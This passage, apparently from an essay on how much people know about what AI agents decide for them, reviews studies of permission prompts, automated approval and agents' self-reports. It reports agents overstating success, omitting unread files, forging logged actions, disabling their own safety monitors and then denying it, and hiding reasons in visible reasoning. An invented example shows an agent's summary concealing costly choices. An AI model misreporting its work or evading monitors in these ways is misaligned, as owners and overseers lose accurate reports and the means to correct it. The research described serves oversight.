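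| Users never see the rejected alternatives | The feed shows only the posts it selected | The owner sees the booking, not the other options | Holds |
| Design hides the working | Users cannot open a list of hidden posts | Details may sit behind a shortcut or in a log | Weakens |
| Finding out costs more than it seems worth | Few people explore the settings | Checking uses up the time that delegation saves | Holds |
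| Firms keep methods secret | Outsiders cannot explain a ranking | Developers publish little about how agents work | Holds |

Only one cause reverses for AI agents, and it is the one that best explains why people do not know that an algorithm is making decisions at all. The causes that hold mostly concern what the system did, how much it did and why. The second premise is therefore false if it means that owners will not know an agent is making decisions for them, but plausible if it means that they will not know how much it decides. One cause may be enough to keep an owner ignorant, so the premise is not half true just because three of the six causes hold. For example, an owner who never opens her agent's log knows no more than she would without one, even if the log is perfect.

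### A simple model

A small model shows how these causes combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

> Share of decisions known = share recorded where the principal can see it × share of those attended to × share of those understood

Each share applies only to the decisions that got through the previous stage, so one low share makes the result low. Alternatives that people never see and decisions made without notice reduce the first share. The difficulty of finding out reduces the second, and secrecy about methods reduces the third. Design can affect any of the three shares.

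Suppose a feed makes 100 decisions in a week about whether to show someone a post. It shows her 50 posts and hides 50, and the hidden ones leave no visible record. She reads 40 of the posts it shows and recognises 20 of those as chosen by software, so she is aware of 20% of the decisions.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions for its owner in the same week. It records 1,800 of them in a log she can open. She reads 1,500 of the entries and understands 1,200, so she knows about 60% of the agent's decisions.

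| | Feed | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a week | 100 | 2,000 |
| Recorded where she can see it | 50 (50%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Attended to | 40 (80% of those recorded) | 1,500 (83% of those recorded) |
| Understood | 20 (50% of those attended to) | 1,200 (80% of those attended to) |
| Share known | 20% | 60% |
| Number unknown | 80 | 800 |

The agent's owner knows about three times as large a share of the decisions as the feed's user does, but she is also unaware of ten times as many. To have only 80 unknown decisions, as the feed's user does, she would have to know about 96% of what the agent decides. Both figures are correct, but the share can be used to argue that agents are more transparent than feeds, and the number to argue that people are losing track. For consent, the number seems more important, since the owner had no chance to object to decisions she did not know about. The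 share is a better guide to whether her general picture of the agent is accurate.

The jump from 100 decisions to 2,000 is also invented, but there is reason to expect the number to rise. Steel discusses interventions that change a system so much that what was true of it before no longer holds. Trott recounts Steel's example of a village in Malaysia where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and they no longer had a reason to provide the feasts and bonuses that had kept those neighbours loyal. Agents could similarly change people's habits by making decisions easier. Someone who used to compare three insurance policies every few years might have an agent compare forty every month. A study of how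 she bought insurance before would not show how many decisions she now has to keep track of.

The example also assumes more reading than most owners would do. At 15 seconds each, 1,500 entries take more than six hours to read, and few people would keep that up for long. Suppose the owner has time for only 200 entries a week and still understands 80% of what she reads. She then knows about 160 decisions, however many the agent makes. That is 8% of 2,000, a smaller share than the feed's user knew, and it falls to 4% if the agent's decisions double. A more complete log would not help, because she already has more entries than she can read. Only studies of owners can show whether they read as many as 200 entries a week, or approve permission prompts without reading them.

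Summaries are the obvious way around this limit. An owner who reads that the agent archived 1,400 newsletters learns of 1,400 decisions in a few seconds, and the summary may give her a better sense of how much the agent decides than the full log would. But she then depends on the summary being accurate and not, for example, counting a job offer as a newsletter.

The model also gives every decision equal weight. An owner who checks only payments above $100 and messages to her employer might know roughly 5% of her agent's decisions and still know most of those that matter to her. But she has to tell the agent, or the system around it, which decisions to show her. That is easy for payments, because each has an amount, but much harder for messages, because an important one may look like the rest until someone reads it.

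## Whether choosing to delegate makes people aware of what they delegate

People choose to use an AI agent, and developers can make it request approval before each action, whereas Facebook never asked its users whether it should hide a post. This difference is the best reason to reject the argument that people will be unaware of what they delegate to AI because they are unaware of today's algorithmic decisions. An owner who approves every step should know when her agent acts and, if she keeps a rough count, how much it does.

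Research on airline pilots gives reason to doubt that choosing to delegate makes people aware of what they delegate. In the 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods ran simulator experiments with experienced pilots of highly automated aircraft. The automation has many modes, each with its own rule for climbing, descending or holding a speed. The pilot selects a mode, but the software can later switch to another by itself, for example when the aircraft nears its target altitude. Sarter and Woods found that pilots could lose track of which mode was active and misjudge what the aircraft would do, even though they had engaged the automation themselves and the cockpit displayed the name of the mode.

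Pilots train for this work and have a strong interest in the outcome because they are on the aircraft. The owner of an agent has neither advantage. But a permission prompt stops the agent until its owner answers, whereas a cockpit display only reports what the automation is doing. Prompts can inform owners only if the owners read them.

### Approving single steps

Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

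If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading. To tell careful readers from careless ones, someone has to slip in a request that a careful reader would refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

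The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of this fall, although the late group may also have included more careless testers, since people who click quickly may get through more prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from earlier work, or they may not have been able to tell that these commands were dangerous.

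The participants also had little to lose if a folder was deleted, because they worked in an environment built for the study that contained none of their own code. Someone with 15 years of family photographs at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much better.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why software should take over approval. Its own software blocked 89% of the same commands, which looks particularly good next to 13.6%. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

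Data from real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. A model graded the harm. Nothing suggests that Anthropic assigned users to the two modes at random, so the comparison cannot show that automated approval caused the lower rate. But in most of the manual-approval sessions that contained such an action, a person presumably could have refused it and did not.

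Many users had already found ways to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. People who do this know they are delegating more, but they give up an unknown number of later notices about what they have delegated.

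### Fewer prompts in plainer language

Programmers' habits may not carry over to people who use agents for email and travel. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which began with email and calendar tasks and included a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

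Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had let eight actions run and had referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They then decided the cases that fell under "ask".

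The table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each case of overreach.

| Overreach action | Participant decided every action | Model reviewed first | Participant wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
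| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All prompts about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who decided every action refused about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. They let through 94% of the actions the tasks required, so they were not refusing at random. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

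Several things made the participants' job easier. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and seven should have been refused, so reading them was often useful. The participants also had nothing else to do, whereas the testers had code to write.

People can knowingly approve overreach. A participant who approves $12 of travel insurance has presumably read what she is buying, and she may want it. Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, which is a reasonable test of what an agent was authorised to do but not of what its owner would welcome. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many may have thought it helpful. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that asking people can keep them informed when the questions are few and easy to understand.

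The third design did worst, which is surprising because those participants had thought about their limits in advance. The 66.8% slightly overstates the problem, because anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it to refuse. If we count every case of overreach, including those that the rules settled, 60% went ahead in the third design, 40% in the first and 46% in the second. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third and first designs was statistically reliable.

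Very little of this overreach came from rules that were too generous. Of the 148 cases that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most people put off deciding how much to delegate. Before the simulated day, they had also answered questions about examples of what an assistant might do, but their answers were a poor guide to what they did. In the third group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out.

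Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, even though about 50% more overreach went ahead in the third than in the first. People therefore can't judge how much they have let through by how in control they feel. The study is limited because participants were paid $10 for an 11-minute simulation, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the third design to even out the groups, although the results were similar without them.

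### What experienced users report

Real owners use agents for months, and that experience could make them better informed or just more relaxed. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* seem to have become a bit of both. Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, and 62.6% sometimes doubted agents' accounts of what they were doing, so at least 41 people must have given both answers.

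The two answers are compatible, because a programmer can know how an agent works in general and still distrust its account of a particular job. Agents do sometimes give false accounts. But her "full understanding" can hardly include the things she doubts. The 18 practitioners interviewed for the same study had to explain what they understood to a researcher, which is harder than ticking a box to say one understands. They were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and other "observable things".

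Of the survey's respondents, 107 were asked about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "I stopped caring". The respondents volunteered through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have cared more about permissions than most users.

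Three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they still looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention. It would protect people well if they could spot the risky requests while skimming, but the experiment with planted commands suggests that they often can't.

Usage records cover far more people than the survey and do not rely on self-reports. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's early 2026 analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted a larger share of work steps, about 9% compared with about 5% for new users.

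Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to their preference. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

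To interrupt an agent, a user has to notice that something is wrong. According to The Decoder, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that they were following the work. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but a user can notice that an agent is stuck without knowing much about what it has done.

Longer steps are also harder to watch. The median step took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Among developers who connected to Anthropic's models directly, 87% of actions in simple tasks involved some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, where an agent presumably had more to decide.

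### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single step, even though much the same people respond to both.

Attention doesn't explain some of this gap. People reject plans when they prefer another approach, and plans may be wrong more often than commands are. But it is hard to object to a plan without reading at least part of it, so a rejection rate of 39% is good evidence that many people read at least part of the plans they are shown.

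Users have better reason to read plans than single requests, because those who read them find something to reject in about two out of five plans but only about three in a hundred requests. Looking for real danger turns up even less. Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous and that reading each takes eight seconds, as it did for Yan's participants. A user would then spend more than two hours reading for each danger she caught, so skipping the requests would seem a sensible use of her time until one caused harm.

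Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. The user can compare a plan with what she wants, which she knows better than anyone, but a single command often makes sense only if she remembers what the agent did in the previous ten minutes. The plan also appears just after she has given the instruction, while a command tends to arrive when she is doing something else.

Rejecting a plan usually changes the direction of the work, but rejecting a command may only lead the agent to look for another way to reach the same result. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

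This is mostly good for consent, because an owner can learn more about the authority she has given from a plan than from a stream of commands. People also appear to read plans, unlike many of the disclosures that companies give their customers.

But a plan is only a prediction of what the agent will do, and it can leave out the details that matter most. Anthropic describes an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches", which are outdated lines of work on a software project. The agent set out to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan to remove old branches could mean either. Another practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too.

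An owner who reads only plans therefore knows what the work is for, but not all the choices the agent made in doing it. An owner who relies on single prompts may have approved 200 actions by evening, with the chance to read each one, yet have no idea of the total or of what most of them were. In the three-factor model, prompts greatly increase the share of decisions recorded where she can see them but do little to increase the share she attends to.

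Researchers have not directly measured how far owners misjudge the total. Yan came close, because the simulation ended with a list of the actions that had gone ahead, which participants saw only after a questionnaire on matters such as effort, control and understanding. Yan could have checked participants' estimates against that list if he or she had also asked them how many actions had gone beyond the assigned tasks.

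### Choices made inside the work

There is one experiment on whether people notice how much an agent shapes their decisions. The Romanian news outlet Mediafax describes the study, by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, and recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

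For each decision about method, the researchers randomly chose one of two reasonable options and instructed the agent to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts, who did not know this, followed the agent's assigned preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Assuming nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the agent had argued for the other option.

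Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against it, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. In their answers after the task, 77% used at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% said explicitly that the arguments had come from AI.

In a questionnaire at the end, 52% of respondents thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. They may have been right, since the agent's preference affected the recommendation much less than it affected the method. 54% of analysts favoured extending the programme to all the farms when the agent did, and 36% when it favoured a different approach. But they probably underestimated the agent's part in the choices leading up to the recommendation. Analysts rarely credited the agent, which suggests this but doesn't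 prove it, since people often don't say where an argument came from even when they remember.

These analysts worked directly with the agent for about an hour, but it had a part in choices they would have described as their own. Permission prompts would not have alerted them to this, because a prompt lets the user decide whether the agent may run a calculation, and someone who has just been persuaded that it is the right calculation will approve it.

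### Automated approval as the default

Most of this evidence comes from people who could expect their agent to ask before acting. Developers are now making agents ask less often. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a system at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, that uses a small model to check actions that need judgement before they run. Cursor has made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

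Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as an option in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on paid plans for individuals and teams, unless users or administrators had fixed another setting. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, which would bring automated approval to many people who have never written a program. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

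Automated approval may well make most users safer. In the experiment with planted commands, the software blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the software had let through. The software does less well on subtler cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, it let through 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the software had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic concedes that automated approval is arguably less safe for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

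But a safer arrangement can leave the owner less informed. An owner who approves prompts without reading them still knows that her agent is doing something, and a hundred prompts in an afternoon give her some sense of how busy it has been. In auto mode, most actions go ahead without a prompt. When the software blocks one, it sends the reason to the agent, which usually looks for another way. Anthropic's system prompts the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Gomes and McPeak report that at Cursor only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once.

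Manual approval never showed owners everything the agent did either, even if they read every approval prompt. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files in the user's working folders and start further agents without asking.

The owner also decides less under the new defaults. She still chooses her agent, but unless she changes the settings, the developer chooses the software that approves the agent's actions and writes the starting rules. Existing users of Claude Code learn of the change from a notice in the product, but new users may not know that people used to answer these questions themselves.

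## Whether agents can tell people what they did

The owner of an AI agent can ask it what it decided for her, which no user of a feed could do. An agent has the details of a job in its working context while it works, and it can describe them in plain language. She can ask, for example, how many messages it answered last night, why it chose one hotel over sixty others, and which of its decisions she might have made differently.

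This is a serious objection, because good answers from the agent would remove most of the remaining causes of ignorance. An owner with time to read only 200 log entries a week could have the agent read the other 1,600 and bring her the dozen that matter. She could see the rejected alternatives without repeating the search, and she could get a total, which she could not get from permission prompts. A human assistant would need hours to account for a week's work in that much detail, but an agent can do it in seconds, every evening. Anyone who stayed ignorant with such an agent would have chosen to.

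The objection works only if the agent's account is accurate and includes the choices that matter to its owner. She can learn what the agent did from its final summary, its answers to her questions, the reasoning some products display while it works, or the action log. The agent writes all of these except the log, which the surrounding system keeps.

### The closing summary

Most owners will see the agent's summary of its work, and many will read nothing else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents with the commands and results that came before each report. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. The accuracy scores for the researchers'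 automated checker imply that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful, so most of what the agents wrote was true.

Many of the unfaithful claims probably concerned how well the work turned out. The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent took, and 3.2% got a quantity wrong, as when an agent added four tasks to a list of pending tasks but reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14.

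This matters because an owner who wrongly believes that a repair worked still knows that her agent attempted it. But the second set of claims probably understates how often agents misreport their actions. Users easily notice when a program still crashes, and complain, but they are much less likely to notice that the agent never ran a command it claimed to have run.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files and report the scope of their review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. Agents claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. About 55% of all the reviews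 were therefore misleading.

The models misled in different ways. Grok 4.6 rarely claimed falsely that a review was complete, but it failed to mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and denied it in the other 36. A reader who checked only whether each sentence was true would have caught Claude Opus 5 far more often than Grok.

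The missing information was often important. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents read more files when they were required to share the work with subagents. But when they still missed some files, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

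These rates do not apply to every kind of task. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But large, tedious jobs are the ones people most want to delegate.

*Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, still misled in about 75% and 59% of incomplete runs, respectively, in the file reviews. Both findings could be right because the tasks differed.

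Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If a grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, a model can earn the same reward with much less effort by making the claim. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a pattern in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. The record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Owners can therefore usually believe an agent that admits to falling short. They have more reason to check claims of success, although they are less inclined to do so.

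### Which false reports users notice

A false summary does less damage if its reader discovers that it is false. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents and language models from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, which they divided into 23 kinds. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

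Only three kinds of failure were more common: continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course of the work (11.5%).

Because the 10.3% is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents misreport what they did. That would require knowing how many jobs the agents had done and how many false reports users had believed, and people don't post about false reports that fooled them. If agents' false reports became harder to detect, their share of the complaints could fall while the true rate rose. People also post more readily about failures that are unusual or infuriating. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge these limits and used the posts only to identify kinds of failure.

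A similar problem affects *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents. They found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes in which a programmer had objected to something. That share grew over about 14 months, but the overall rate of such episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. Agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution. But the study counted an error only if the programmer objected, so the data would miss most errors that agents corrected before anyone complained.

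Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Participants first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then each read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated how serious and how noticeable each one was. Severity and noticeability correlated at −0.61, so the failures people rated as more serious tended to be those they rated as harder to notice. The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included misreporting actions and taking consequential steps without asking.

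The correlation is based on average ratings for each of the 23 kinds of failure, so it doesn't show whether individual users who notice less are harmed more. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and nobody had to spot a real failure. Some participants may have rated a failure as serious because it would be hard to notice, which would produce the same correlation even if hidden failures did no more damage than visible ones.

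The survey also suggests that people's memories are a poor guide to what their agents have done. Only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific failure unaided, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each kind. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. The number of participants who had experienced a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often participants recalled it (−0.06) and with its rank among the Reddit posts (0.03). Reading a scenario can make people recognise an experience they did not quite have, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

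### Answers to questions

An owner who doubts a summary can question the agent. The agent still writes the answer, but the owner chooses the subject, which should make it harder for the agent to leave things out. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent claimed to have fixed a database. When the user reported the same errors, the agent looked again and found that its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of about six minutes of recorded working time, although a few long cases raised the average to nearly 13. These cases don't show how often challenges succeed, because the researchers chose only cases that ended in an admission.

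Agents can also give false answers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor during a coding job in October 2026, then told the programmer that it had not. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* adds that staff had already noticed the change when they asked about it. An owner who knows only what her agent tells her would not have that evidence against the denial. The agent's confidence may not help her judge its answer either, since Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

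An agent's answers about its work also get less reliable as time passes. An agent can lose details when its software condenses a long record of its work, as Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to wait. An agent that resumes the work in a new session has only the notes saved from earlier sessions. If a user asks on Friday what it did on Monday, its answer may depend on Monday's summary, including any mistakes in it.

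The owner also has to know what to ask. She can ask why the agent declined an invitation she knows about, but she has no reason to ask about a message she never saw. The best question available is probably which decisions she might have made differently. But to answer it well, the agent has to recognise where its judgement differs from hers, and if it had recognised this earlier, it might have decided differently.

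### Training agents to admit lapses

OpenAI has tried to train models to report honestly whether they did what they should have done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking that can write a report after its main answer. This "confession" lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, another model scored the confession for honesty and completeness. Admitting a lapse did not reduce the reward for the main answer, so hiding one earned the model no extra reward.

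In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions of a model trained to write sentences of specified lengths. The scoring model was bad at counting. The writing model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not contain 12 words, and the scorer often accepted this. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and eventually it confessed to nearly all its failures. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened because getting the lengths right is hard but admitting that they are wrong is easy, and even a weak scorer can confirm the admission once someone points to the sentence.

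Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports an average of 4.4% for what it calls false negatives. This is the share of all cases in which the model both broke an instruction and did not confess. The share of lapses that it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

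Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not detected. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but an agent that misunderstands its owner still cannot report a mistake it has not detected. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misread the programmer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes they studied.

Confessions are also mostly about broken instructions, and much of what people delegate involves no instruction. An agent that accepts a low fee for a client's job may have obeyed its owner perfectly if she told it only to keep the client happy. The list of judgement calls is the part of a confession most likely to mention this choice, which could be very useful to owners. But OpenAI tested whether the model admitted bad behaviour, not whether it listed the choices a user would have wanted to make herself. Barak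 and colleagues concede that a model might answer questions honestly and still not raise what nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept.

### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and some products show users this text, which can reveal things that the final answer hides. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini how it knew something about the user's past activity. Gemini claimed to have inferred it, but its displayed reasoning showed that it had decided not to reveal the source. The case comes from a collection of posts on X, which, like the Reddit posts, can include only the deceptions that people discovered.

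The reasoning a model displays may not include the real reasons for its decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models gave plausible explanations that left out the true causes of their decisions. Seeing the reasoning also does not guarantee that someone can use it to detect a problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system that was given the correct answers to questions about security flaws in software still did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In a different task, a monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although the researchers could not isolate a compact mechanism inside the model that explained the change.

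OpenAI has become more cautious about relying on models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a longer OpenAI document that calls the decline "substantial". The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

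Astra also uses a technique called looped Transformers. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy and extend it until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. The experts did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

Even if an agent's reasoning were perfectly honest, it would be of limited use to an owner who wants to know how much she has delegated. For a long job, the reasoning could be longer than the log, and she would have to find the important decisions in it herself. Reasoning is more useful for investigating a decision she already knows about.

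### The action log

The system around the agent writes the log, so the log can be accurate even when the agent's own account is not. Yang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues needed these logs to identify misleading reports. In the file reviews, for example, the log recorded which files an agent had actually opened.

A log records what happened, but usually not why, and it can't list an email the agent decided not to write. It can also show that an operation succeeded without showing whether it achieved what the owner wanted. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported that a website's new version was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result in the log was for an older version. Owners can check some entries against other evidence, such as a bank statement or a reply from the person who received the message.

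The log is independent only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of forged actions. Agents may rarely do this in ordinary work, but it is a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

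Raw logs are also hard to read because, as Mittal and colleagues point out, they list events in order without relating them to what the user delegated. Software can do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when the researchers gave it the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

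A checker of this kind could make summaries much more trustworthy. But it starts from the claims in the summary, so it is better at catching false claims than omissions. To find omissions, someone has to start from the log and decide which entries the owner would want to know about.

### Four hundred actions in ten lines

An invented example shows how much a mostly accurate summary can leave out. A freelance translator asks her agent to get her inbox and calendar in order before she goes on holiday. It takes 400 actions overnight. This would be a long job for a coding agent, since by figures that Tang and colleagues cite, one collection of 6,000 sessions averaged about 59 actions each. In the morning she reads this report:

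1. Cleared the inbox, with no unread messages left.
2. Archived 120 newsletters and notifications.
3. Deleted 22 junk messages.
4. Replied to 15 routine messages.
5. Resolved 6 clashes in your calendar.
6. Unsubscribed you from 5 mailing lists.
7. Renewed your dictionary software.
8. Sent Ana the glossary she asked for.
9. Left two messages from your sister for you to answer.
10. Everything else is up to date.

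The numbers are all correct and cover the 170 actions that changed something. The other 230 were searches and opened messages. The translator now has a better idea of how much her agent did than any Facebook user had of how much the filter did. She still does not know about six of the agent's choices, which the full log would help her find.

| What the agent did | How the summary covers it | What she does not learn |
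|---|---|---|
| Accepted €900 for a job she had priced at €1,200 | Replied to 15 routine messages | She will earn €300 less |
| Permanently deleted an enquiry from a new customer | Deleted 22 junk messages | One message was not junk |
| Gave Ana access to a folder of 40 client files | Sent Ana the glossary | Ana can open the other files |
| Moved a hospital appointment back by six weeks | Resolved 6 clashes | Which commitment gave way |
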